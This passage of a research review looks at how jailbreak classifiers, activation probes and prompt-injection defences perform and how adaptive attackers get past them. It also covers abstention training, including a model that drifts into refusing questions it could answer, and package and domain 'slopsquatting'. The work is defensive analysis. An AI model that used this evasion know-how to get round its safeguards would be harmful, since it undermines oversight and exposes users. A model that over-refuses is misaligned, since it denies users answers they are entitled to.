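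| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Plain attacks missed | Attacks in very long inputs missed | New jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Google DeepMind's chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

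The linear probe missed nearly every attack in very long inputs because it averages scores over the whole text. If 100 harmful tokens score 0.9 each and the other 999,900 tokens score 0.01, the average is still about 0.01, so the harmful passage barely changes it. The chosen probe instead uses the highest score in any short stretch of text. Using the highest score can cause false alarms. One rejected design flagged 82% of long harmless inputs, but the chosen probe flagged 1.2%.

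A system that used the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. This supports Anthropic's approach of screening with a probe first. But the chosen probe missed more than 40% of the new jailbreaks, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

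Reflection AI, another developer, reports better detection from a probe designed for long tasks in which a model uses tools. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided conversations into short passages and trained the probe on more than a million labelled ones. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the same rules. The comparison favours the probe because another model labelled both the training and the test passages, and only the probe was trained on those labels. Alfano and colleagues also left out passages that the labelling model marked as unclear. On single requests outside a long task, the general-purpose models did better than the probe when few false alarms were acceptable.

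The probe flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations in this deliberately difficult test, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary programming sessions. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the system's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against their model. If every attack the probe flagged counts as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, down from 77. The software that produced these attacks was never run against the probe, so the test doesn't show what an attacker would do after being blocked.

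### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that most published tests are flawed because inventors of defences usually test them on a fixed list of old attacks, or with general attack software that they haven't adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each of twelve defences, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences, which add instructions to the model's prompt to protect against prompt injection, had allowed as few as 1% of the standard attacks but failed more than 95% of the time against the adapted attack.

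*The Attacker Moves Second* gives its attackers plenty of computing power because it tests whether anyone can break a defence, not how much effort that takes. Effort still matters to a company, because a safeguard that takes a skilled attacker 50 hours to break will stop many people who would have used a jailbreak that took ten minutes. But a test can measure that effort only if the attacker is free to respond to the defence. Tests must therefore use an attacker who knows how the defence works and can keep changing the attack.

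Anthropic's trials with human testers largely meet this standard, since the testers knew the design and could learn from each failure. The 4.4% success rate in its automated test is weaker evidence, although some of those attacks targeted classifiers. Reflection AI's replay doesn't meet the standard at all. A model wrote each of Google DeepMind's new jailbreaks in a single attempt, so a persistent attacker would probably get through more often than the table shows.

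Checking a model's output with ordinary program code did survive an adaptive test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking model revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to try to extract secrets from nine protected set-ups. Every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed, but the output check leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That result probably doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, because a program can search an answer for a known secret, but nobody can list every dangerous answer in advance.

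### The cost of caution

A developer can make almost any classifier catch more attacks by lowering its threshold, but it will then also block more harmless requests. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a false positive rate of 0.1% would block about 1,000 harmless ones, and the 44% refusal rate of Anthropic's prototype would block about 440,000.

The choice of threshold should depend on the effect of each change. If raising the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.05% to 0.1% increases the number of harmful requests caught from 90 to 95, the developer stops five more harmful requests by blocking 500 more harmless ones, or 100 for each. That may be worthwhile for biological weapons but not for minor fraud. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are so rare. Anthropic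 leaned further towards blocking with Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers have a deliberate safety margin.

An average rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. If 10,000 of the million requests are about biology, and the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of those and nothing else, its overall rate is only 0.05%. When Anthropic retrained its classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic lets some organisations use its models without the classifiers after checking that they are legitimate and handle information securely. These exemptions help researchers with a recognised employer more than students or amateurs, and attackers could exploit them by stealing an exempt customer's login details.

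False alarms are more likely in long tasks. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a task with 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of at least one. A single block can end the task for an agent working alone, so Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of whole conversations flagged.

### Open-weight models

Most of these layers work only while the developer runs the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards, the developer sees no logs and has no account to close. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies, so a fix for a new jailbreak protects only those who choose to install it. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still add its own screening, but an attacker can use another copy.

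The remaining option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, says developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it. Unlearning may be easy to reverse by retraining the model on a small set of examples. Filtering is limited because the same biology can help with vaccines and with weapons, and a model may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. A user can also supply the missing material in the prompt.

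*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether adding circuit breaking to filtering could make up for this. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal computations break down on harmful subjects. The combination resisted attacks that put examples in the prompt, but circuit breaking added little, if anything, to the model's resistance to retraining. Circuit Breakers, a published version of the method, was also one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues got past.

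Protecting one model doesn't necessarily stop other models from gaining its abilities. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, training open-weight models on harmless answers from a protected leading model closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability. A classifier that blocks only harmful answers would not stop this, because each answer is harmless on its own.

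## Tests of methods that reduce factual errors

Several methods make models more accurate on ordinary questions, but researchers have rarely tested them against attackers who exploit the remaining errors. This matters especially for software packages, because a check that catches a name the model invented will miss it once an attacker registers a package under that name.

### Training a model to admit uncertainty

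In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models with the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. They included a confidence target, such as 0.9, with each question.

An earlier attempt had failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the target. He and colleagues blame a common training algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose six of eight answers are right and earn 1 point each. With a penalty of 1 point, each wrong answer scores 1.5 below the average, and with a penalty of 9 points it scores 7.5 below. After the division,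 both become −1.73, so the model isn't trained to be more cautious under the target with the larger penalty.

They removed the division. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a model with 4 billion parameters abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% target. Multiplying these averages suggests that wrong answers fell from about 26% of all questions to 10%, while right answers fell from 55% to 41%.

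Rewarding abstention can also make a model drift towards refusing everything, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and the model gets 60% of questions right. Answering everything scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 4.5 = −1.2 points per question, so refusing everything, which scores zero, is an improvement. The model would score best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds 82%. But as it answers less often, the training signal that could restore good answers weakens, and so does the pull towards the original model that developers add to prevent such drift. Within ten training steps in one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

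Che and colleagues suggest having the model always answer and report its confidence, while software withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. They score a reported confidence c as 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time then gets the highest average score by reporting 0.7. The model that He and colleagues trained didn't collapse, so direct training can work. Their training included many low targets, for which guessing is rewarded, and this may have helped.

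*KARL* and *REIN* use repeated samples during training to estimate which questions the model can answer. *KARL* (2026) bases its rewards for answering or abstaining on this estimate, and trains in two stages to avoid a premature collapse. *REIN* (2026) counts a question as one the model can answer if at least one sampled answer is right. It penalises abstaining on these questions and rewards "I don't know" on the rest. The estimate depends on the number of samples. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, eight samples will all be wrong 43% of the time. With 32 samples this falls to 3%, but sampling takes four times as much compute.

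The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Abstention training helps when a model is unsure, but a slopsquatter looks for package names that the model invents consistently. The model may be confident about those names, so a lower overall error rate doesn't show that training has removed them.

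### Unlearning invented packages

Unlearning targets the invented names directly. In a study from May 2026, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, retrained two coding models using a loop:

1. The current model answers 20 coding requests several times, then lists the packages that the code or the task needs.
2. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list and labels it real or invented.
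3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. The model trains on the same answers several times before writing new ones.
4. When a request stops producing inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords it to need the same packages, and the loop repeats.

Both the repetition and the rewording helped reduce the number of invented packages. With only one training pass over each batch of answers, the smaller model still invented 13.8% of the packages it named, and without rewording the rate stayed above 10%. The table shows the results of the full method. The coding scores are averages over four tests of whether the model's programs work.

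| Model | Invented packages: before / after | Coding score: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 21.2% / 2.6% | 67.0% / 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion parameters | 27.8% / 6.1% | 77.4% / 73.2% |

The smaller model invented 88% fewer packages, and its coding score rose slightly, although it fell by about three points on one of the four tests. The larger model's coding score fell by 4.2 points on average and by almost eight on one test. Ordinary retraining on examples without invented packages has caused a much larger drop. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which it cut another DeepSeek model's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7% but also cut its coding score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

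The 40 test requests were reworded versions of the 20 training requests. The results therefore show that the improvement holds when the wording changes, but not that it extends to new programming tasks. Spracklen and colleagues also chose requests that produced unusually many inventions, so the starting rates are higher than in ordinary use.

The loop also depends on a package list that contains no malicious packages. If an attacker has already registered a name the model invented, the second step labels it real and the third makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues warn about this and advise checking the saved list for malicious registrations first. They did not test the method against an attacker.

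### Retrieval and planted sources

Retrieval helps most with facts newer than the model's training data. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to download recent projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They gave the agent only each project's name, so it had to supply the owner's name to complete the address.

Across three models and 1,381 runs that produced an address, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the agent searched the web first, and 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. The agent skipped the search in 32% of these runs, so only 64% of addresses overall were correct. Whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request. An application could prevent many of these errors by requiring a search. But for one project whose name clashed with another's, all three models gave a wrong address about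 half the time, even with a phrasing that worked well for most projects.

Retrieval helps reduce factual errors because the model bases its answers on the retrieved text. This also means the model can repeat a false statement that an attacker has planted in that text, as in the *PoisonedRAG* experiment.

A test of average accuracy may not reveal this problem. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions wrongly from memory but only 5% when it retrieves genuine sources. An attacker plants texts that affect 1% of questions, and the model gives the attacker's answer to 90% of those. The overall error rate with retrieval is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 90%, or about 5.9%, still far below 20%. But on the questions the attacker chose, the error rate has risen from 20% to 90%.

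### Repeated sampling

Another way to detect errors is to ask the same question several times and reject the answers if they differ. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, asking just twice greatly reduced wrong answers.

But the method works worst on errors that an attacker can predict. Suppose software accepts a package name only if it appears in at least eight of ten answers. An invented name with a 50% chance of appearing in each answer passes about 5% of the time, while one with a 95% chance, which an attacker would register instead, passes about 99% of the time.

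Spira and colleagues found such stable errors when they asked models for the address of a project called vibe-kanban. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong owner all 100 times. Claude Opus 4.5 also gave one wrong owner every time, but a different one, so comparing the two models' answers would have revealed a problem. Comparing models would still miss the package names that all five of Churilov's models invented. Raj and Sahu recommend a backup model from a different family because their two Llama models often invented the same names, but they didn't test such a pair.

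### Seven defences compared

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared seven defences on eight small open models and four programming languages. The table shows the share of package names that the models invented, first for ordinary requests and then for requests to install a package that doesn't exist. The averages are partly calculated from the published rates and weight all 32 combinations of model and language equally.

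| Method | What it does | Ordinary requests | Requests with a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Adds package information from the registry | 18.1% | 59.3% |
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the most likely token | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Self-Refine | Has the model review and revise its answer | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Nudging | Uses another model's tokens when the first is unsure | 26.5% | 73.8% |
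| No defence | Picks tokens partly at random | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Contrastive decoding | Discounts tokens that a weaker model also favours | 29.8% | 74.8% |
| ALCD | Applies DoLa's adjustment only to some tokens | 33.8% | 81.1% |
| DoLa | Favours tokens that gain support in the model's later layers | 38.0% | 84.9% |

Retrieval had the lowest rate on ordinary requests in 19 of the 32 combinations, but it raised the average rate for JavaScript from 23.4% to 36.1%. The paper suggests checking the JavaScript package index and the search settings before using retrieval. Liu and colleagues also found retrieval unreliable. In their tests on five models, it lowered the invention rate for four, mostly by less than one percentage point, and raised it slightly for the fifth.

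A model can avoid inventing packages by recommending none, so the paper also scored how well the recommendations matched the task. Greedy decoding gave the best balance of fewer inventions and useful suggestions. However, it normally gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a request, which weakens security by making the remaining inventions easier to predict.

When a request contained a false name, only retrieval and Self-Refine lowered the average share of named packages that the models invented, and it was still about 60%. An attacker could cause such requests by putting a false package name in a tutorial that developers copy. However, the test requests weren't tailored to each defence, and the retrieval system searched genuine registry data, so the test didn't cover an attacker who plants packages in the registry.

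### Allowing only names on a list

*PackMonitor* prevents a model from inventing package names. When the model begins a package name after an installation command, the software blocks every token that can't lead to a name on a supplied list. For example, if the list lacks "google-protobuf", the model can't complete that name, even if it would otherwise be likely to.

In tests on five open models, this method reduced the number of invented package names in Python installation commands to zero. Answers took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long, and coding scores didn't change. The tests covered only installation commands in chats, so the result doesn't extend to packages named in configuration files or to whole tasks done by coding agents.

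The method guarantees that a name is on the list, not that the package is safe or suitable. If the list is a copy of the whole registry, the model can still recommend a malicious package registered before the copy was made. A short list of approved packages gives much better protection, but someone has to review each addition.

### Registry checks and package detectors

Once the model has answered, the simplest check is to look up each package name in the registry. The check has to allow for built-in modules and packages registered under a different name, which would otherwise cause false alarms.

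If nobody has registered an invented package name, the lookup fails and the software can warn the developer. The installation would have failed anyway, so the check mostly saves time, though it can also stop the name from staying in a file until an attacker registers it. Once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds, so the check doesn't protect the developer from the attacker's package, no matter how often it runs.

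Two detectors therefore also examine a package's registry listing, or metadata. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) reports a test of the June 2026 detector on 1,734 answers from six models. This detector gives each warning a probability, which is about 0.98 for an unregistered name and about 0.30 for a package registered in the last 180 days with no named author. A company could review packages that score above 0.20 and block only those above 0.90. The 0.30 is an engineering judgement, not a measured rate of malicious packages.

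| June detector | Warnings | Correct warnings | Precision (share of warnings that are correct) | Recall (share of inventions caught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup only | 225 | 215 | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| Lookup and metadata | 235 | 215 | 91.5% | 88.1% |

The metadata check added ten warnings about two registered packages. The test counted every registered package as real, so any warning about one, even a malicious one, counted as an error. Hillah and colleagues do not say that either package is malicious. Their figures therefore don't measure how well the check detects attackers. All the invented packages came from 600 answers to requests about obscure or made-up libraries, and none came from 1,134 answers to more realistic programming tasks.

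Raj and Sahu's August 2026 detector uses a classifier to examine registered packages. A simple rule using only the number of maintainers and whether a package had a GitHub link did about as well, though some test sets had as few as two invented examples.

The share of requests that ended without a warning rose from 62% after the first answer to 76% after a retry and the use of a larger model. These figures do not account for errors the detector could not recognise.

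The researchers do not report a false positive rate for packages in everyday use. They acknowledge that the detector may flag new, legitimate packages for months, because these often have no listed maintainers or GitHub link. An attacker could also fill in a convincing listing, which the researchers did not test.

### Extra checks and their costs

A stronger defence must check more than whether a package's name exists, or limit what a bad package can do. Each additional measure has drawbacks.

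| Measure | How it helps | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum package age | Gives others time to notice a malicious package | Delays new packages and urgent fixes | An attacker can register a name early and wait |
| Known publisher | Makes an unknown attacker stand out | Burdens small and new projects | An attacker can forge details or steal a trusted account |
| Download history | Flags packages that few people use | Penalises specialised packages | An attacker can inflate the count with automated downloads |
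| Approved list | Blocks every package that nobody has reviewed | Takes staff time and slows development | A reviewer can approve a malicious package |
| Isolated installation | Keeps the package away from passwords and other systems | Takes effort to set up and can break normal tools | The code may do its damage later, in the finished product |

The age requirement should apply to both the package and the version the developer installs, since an attacker could publish a harmless package and add malicious code later. An approved list should specify versions for the same reason.

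Developers can combine these measures, for example by installing approved packages automatically and sending the rest for review in an isolated environment. This also protects against a false package name that an attacker planted in a tutorial, because it doesn't depend on predicting which names a model will invent.

### Protection against different kinds of error

The remedies differ most in how well they work against an attacker. In the next table, an ordinary error is one nobody exploits, a predictable error is one an attacker waits for, and a caused error comes from material an attacker has planted.

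| Remedy | Ordinary error | Predictable error | Caused error | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention training | Reduces wrong answers | May miss confident errors | Unknown | Ordinary questions |
| Unlearning | Reduces invented packages | Helps if it starts before the attacker registers the name | May reinforce a malicious package | Reworded training requests |
| Retrieval | Usually helps | Helps if the search finds an honest source | Can repeat a planted falsehood | Ordinary requests, false names and planted texts |
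| Repeated sampling | Catches unstable answers | Misses stable errors | Misses errors that a planted source makes stable | Ordinary questions |
| Registry lookup | Catches unregistered names | Fails after registration | Fails if the planted name is registered | Ordinary and obscure requests |
| Metadata checks | Add warnings about suspicious packages | May catch a hasty registration | May catch a planted package | Some leading prompts, but no forged listings |
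| Approved list | Blocks unknown packages | Blocks names nobody has approved | Blocks planted names nobody has approved | List restriction tested, but not the review process |

For a more realistic test of package defences, researchers could register harmless packages under names that models often invent and give some of them convincing listings. They could then count how many of these packages each defence lets through and how many legitimate packages it blocks. In the work described here, Raj and Sahu came closest with a narrower test of the table their detector uses to match names in code to installation names. They used simulated attacker packages to confirm that the table would not clear a suspicious package that was already registered.

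## What has been observed in use

In laboratory tests, models often invent names that an attacker could register. There is less evidence from real use. Researchers have registered invented names and recorded the downloads, and they have found malicious web domains that models also invent. It is much harder to prove that an attacker chose a name because models invent it. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks, and it seldom shows how often an attack succeeds.

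### Harmless packages under invented names

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a tool called huggingface-cli. Developers install it as part of a package with a different name, but models repeatedly generated instructions to install "huggingface-cli" from PyPI, where no package of that name existed. While working at the security company Lasso, Lanyado registered an empty package under that name and counted more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months (*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, 2024).

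Automated scanners also download new packages, so Lanyado uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from them. This control doesn't separate developers who followed a model's advice from those who guessed the name, which would be easy because the tool really is called huggingface-cli. A better control would have been a plausible name that models never suggest. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads for roughly the same period, and says it is unclear whether generated code caused them. Download counts also overstate the number of people, because a company's build system may fetch the same package many times.

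Lanyado found that several large companies used or recommended the package in their public code. For example, the installation instructions for an Alibaba research project included it, so anyone who followed them would have installed his package without consulting a model. It isn't clear where the mistake started. A person may have copied it from a model, or models may have learned it from documents like these instructions.

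The origin of another invented name, react-codeshift, is much clearer. It looks like a blend of two real package names, jscodeshift and react-codemod. For *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026), Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, searched public code for commands that use npx, a tool that downloads an npm package and runs it immediately. Nobody had ever published a package called react-codeshift, but 237 repositories mentioned it by the time Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026.

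He traced the name to a single change in October 2025, when someone added 47 model-written "skills", files of instructions that coding agents load and follow, to a public repository. At least two told the agent to run react-codeshift. About 100 of the 237 repositories were copies that kept the file in its original place. One user had put it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. The 237 repositories therefore trace back to one model error that people copied, so a name can spread even if models rarely invent it again.

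The new package had about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen says that an unused package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none afterwards. He attributes the later 12 to AI agents following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts don't distinguish agents from people trying the same instructions. The package also had far fewer downloads than huggingface-cli, which averaged more than 300 a day by Lanyado's count. Eriksen's package was a harmless placeholder, but an attacker might profit from even one download if the machine held valuable passwords.

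Aikido has also found a malicious package, "unused-imports", that may be a real case of slopsquatting. A model might give that name to a developer who wants eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a legitimate tool for tidying code. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that the malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. npm has since put it under a security hold. But people shorten names too, and Durnas acknowledges that Aikido can't prove why attackers choose the names they do.

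A successful attack of this kind could easily go unnoticed. The developer sees a normal installation, and an investigator who later finds the package can examine its code but usually not the conversation that led the developer to install it. So the lack of proven victims is weak evidence that there are none.

### Unit 42's phantom domain study

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published on June 30, 2026, looks for the same problem in web addresses. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering and other security products. It used software to research the products and websites of 913 brands and write 685,339 questions about them. Two small, inexpensive models from 2025 answered the questions at three levels of randomness, producing 2.1 million different addresses.

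| Result | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as malicious | 13,229 | 0.61% |
| High risk, such as parked domains | 41,313 | 1.90% |
| Did not lead to a working site | 809,455 | 37.28% |

Of the malicious addresses, 67.2% spread malware and 16.2% were phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal information. Another 13.7% offered unwanted software such as adware, and 3.0% belonged to servers that control infected machines.

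These shares don't show how often ordinary users receive a bad address, because Unit 42 designed its questions to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, and ignored answers that contained no address. The study is better evidence of what an attacker could extract from a model by trying.

A model may also have learned some of the 13,229 malicious addresses from its training text, and those sites may have been malicious already or become so later. Unit 42 calls all the addresses hallucinated without separating remembered ones from invented ones. One model gave far more nonexistent addresses than the other (44.6% against 27.5%), but their shares of malicious addresses were close, at 0.64% and 0.56%. Changing the randomness also affected the nonexistent share much more than the malicious one. That pattern fits remembered addresses at least as well as invented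 ones. A user who visits a malicious site is in danger either way, but an attacker who relies on remembered addresses isn't exploiting hallucination.

Unit 42's best-known figure is the roughly 250,000 domains that anyone could register. It got this figure by reducing the 809,455 nonexistent addresses to their parent domains and keeping the unregistered ones. This conflicts with its report that only 10.8% of those addresses, or about 87,000, were on entirely unregistered domains, because 87,000 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains. It describes the other addresses as made-up pages or subdomains of existing sites.

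The categories may describe the form of each address rather than whether its domain exists. In one of the study's cases, the models invented a subdomain of an unregistered domain. If many addresses were like that, the total of 250,000 could be right, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

### The postal service and other cases

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list and monitored new registrations. It gives six examples of domains that both its models and an attacker came up with.

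| Target | When someone registered the domain | What Unit 42 found |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days after the models invented it | Phishing site for payment details |
| National postal service | 51 days after | Malicious Android app |
| Sports betting company | 45 days after | Copy of the site that stole logins |
| Competing betting company | 40 days after | Same operator and design |
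| Regional European bank | 35 days after | A new registration of an old domain |
| Large bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | Site that stole corporate logins |

The marketplace case is the most detailed. On March 8, 2026, the two models between them produced 13 addresses on one unregistered domain that resembled the marketplace's name. The domain appeared even at the lowest level of randomness. On March 31, an attacker registered it and put up a phishing kit called Montana Empire, which copied the real shop and collected card details and identity document data. The kit's operator could also relay the one-time passwords that banks send to customers.

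Unit 42 recovered the kit from the server and found a project folder left by an AI coding assistant. Session logs showed that the attacker had used the assistant to copy the real shop's pages, write the server software and build a control system based on the messaging service Telegram. Unit 42 describes this as a closed loop, in which the attacker and the researchers reached the domain through the same kind of model prediction. However, the logs it describes cover only how the attacker built the kit, so the attacker may have chosen the domain without a model's help.

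In the other postal case, on February 18, the models invented an administrator's address at an app-themed domain. An attacker registered the domain on April 10 and used it to persuade visitors to install the malicious app. The site closely copied the postal service's branding and falsely claimed more than two million users.

### Whether the attackers got the names from a model

When a model invents a domain that is also malicious, the attacker did not necessarily register it because of the model. Phishers commonly combine a brand with a plausible word, such as "login" or "business", and several of the domains in Unit 42's cases have this form. Models learned from text full of real addresses that follow the same pattern, so a model and a phisher could easily choose the same name independently.

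A long watch list also makes coincidences likely. Suppose that, without help from a model, phishers register one in 10,000 plausible brand-related domains in two months. A list of 250,000 such domains would then produce about 25 matches. Six published examples therefore can't show that attackers are consulting models, especially since one operator registered both betting domains within 18 minutes.

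The case of the bank in the United Arab Emirates is the strongest evidence for coincidence. An attacker registered the domain on April 1, 2025, 11 months before Unit 42's system generated it. Unit 42 reasonably presents the case as confirmation that such names are predictable, saying that people and models had "independently converged" on the domain. But if they did so here, they may have done so in the other cases too. The case also conflicts with Unit 42's claim that both models were released before anyone registered the malicious domains, because Unit 42 dates one model's release to June 2025.

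Unit 42 also doesn't report that any victim reached one of these sites through a model's answer. Its questions about the marketplace covered payment testing, an administrator's dashboard and a billing page, which mostly interest developers. The phishing site targeted shoppers, who may have arrived through ordinary messages or advertisements.

A fairer test would compare the watch list with a second list of equally plausible domains that the models had not suggested. If attackers registered names from the watch list much more often, that would be good evidence of a connection, though not proof that they had consulted a model. Records of how visitors reached the sites would help show whether victims were arriving there through the models' suggestions.

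The watch list may still be useful even if attackers think of the names themselves. A new domain has no bad reputation for a filter to detect, so a warning on the day of registration is valuable. Its value depends on the number of false alarms, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many domains on its list had harmless owners.

### The npm campaign of August 2026

In early August 2026, an attacker published hundreds of malicious packages on npm. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* attributes the names to slopsquatting in its headline, but the article says only that the packages "appear to use" slopsquatted or randomly generated names. It reports no test of whether any model recommends packages with these names. If the names did come from slopsquatting, this would be by far the largest known case.

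Other companies that tracked the campaign described the names differently. The campaign's usual name comes from Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages*, and Socket keeps a separate count in *Flooding Dropper*. CloudSEK, which calls the campaign TXTBOOK, published the fullest analysis of the names.

| Tracker | Count | Account of the names |
|---|---|---|
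| OpenSourceMalware | 788 packages | Apparently slopsquatted or random |
| Sonatype | 846 components | Recurring terms combined with other words |
| Socket | 865 artifacts from 789 packages | None |
| CloudSEK | 993 packages | Copies of one company's private package names |

CloudSEK concludes that the campaign was a dependency confusion attack on T-Bank, a Russian financial group formerly called Tinkoff. Many companies keep private packages on an internal server. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, badly configured build software may fetch the public one instead. The attack doesn't require a model to invent a package name or a developer to mistype one.

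The names are good evidence for this explanation. CloudSEK matched 850 of the 993 names to T-Bank by their prefixes, which include the names of the bank's products and internal tools. Some contain long paths to internal services that would be almost impossible to guess. CloudSEK thinks the attacker had a real inventory of the bank's systems, perhaps from a leaked configuration file or a former employee. The bank's open-source projects would also have revealed some of its naming conventions.

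The malware's behaviour also points to the bank. Its second stage contains the addresses of three of the group's servers, and in three test runs it looked up the bank's internal package server before contacting the attacker. CloudSEK infers that the program was checking whether it was inside the bank's network. OpenSourceMalware found the same three addresses but thought they might be used for connectivity checks or as decoys.

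An independent advisory, OSV's *MAL-2026-12276* (2026), supports CloudSEK's reading. This entry in a public vulnerability database reproduces an analysis of one of the packages by Amazon's security scanner. According to the analysis, the package's name imitates an internal Tinkoff convention and is consistent with dependency confusion. Attackers had also recently used the method on npm. In May, Microsoft (2026) described 33 malicious packages, some with names that mirrored companies' internal package names.

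The attacker may have used a model to extend the list, since names for buttons and menus are easy to generate. Even so, the campaign would be slopsquatting only if models recommended the names to victims, and none of these advisories includes a test of that. The published evidence shows only that the names look like model output, and it supports dependency confusion much better than slopsquatting.

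The label affects what a company should do. Checking a model's package recommendations wouldn't protect T-Bank if its build software fetched the wrong package automatically. CloudSEK instead recommends configuring the software so that it can never fetch packages with private names from the public registry. Blocking known names helps less, because the attacker can publish more. After npm removed nine of the first ten packages CloudSEK had found, publishing resumed within about 25 hours.

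CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack succeeded. The attacker published hundreds of packages, but that count doesn't measure how many machines they reached. A database that relied on the first headline would have added more than 700 cases of slopsquatting, none of them confirmed.

### False vulnerability reports at curl

The harm from false findings is better documented, because the curl project counted them. Curl is free software for transferring data, which its developers estimate has tens of billions of installations. In 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that it would stop paying at the end of January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

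Most reports were wrong even before models became common. In the programme's first five and a half years, 73 of 477 reports (about 15%) described real vulnerabilities, and about 65% described no fault at all. In 2025 the share describing real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Many of the new reports were long, convincing accounts of flaws that a model had made up.

Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If 15% of reports are real, the team spends roughly 10 to 80 hours on assessment for every vulnerability it confirms. If 5% are real, it spends roughly 30 to 240 hours. The actual time was probably towards the lower end, because the worst reports take only minutes to dismiss, but some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

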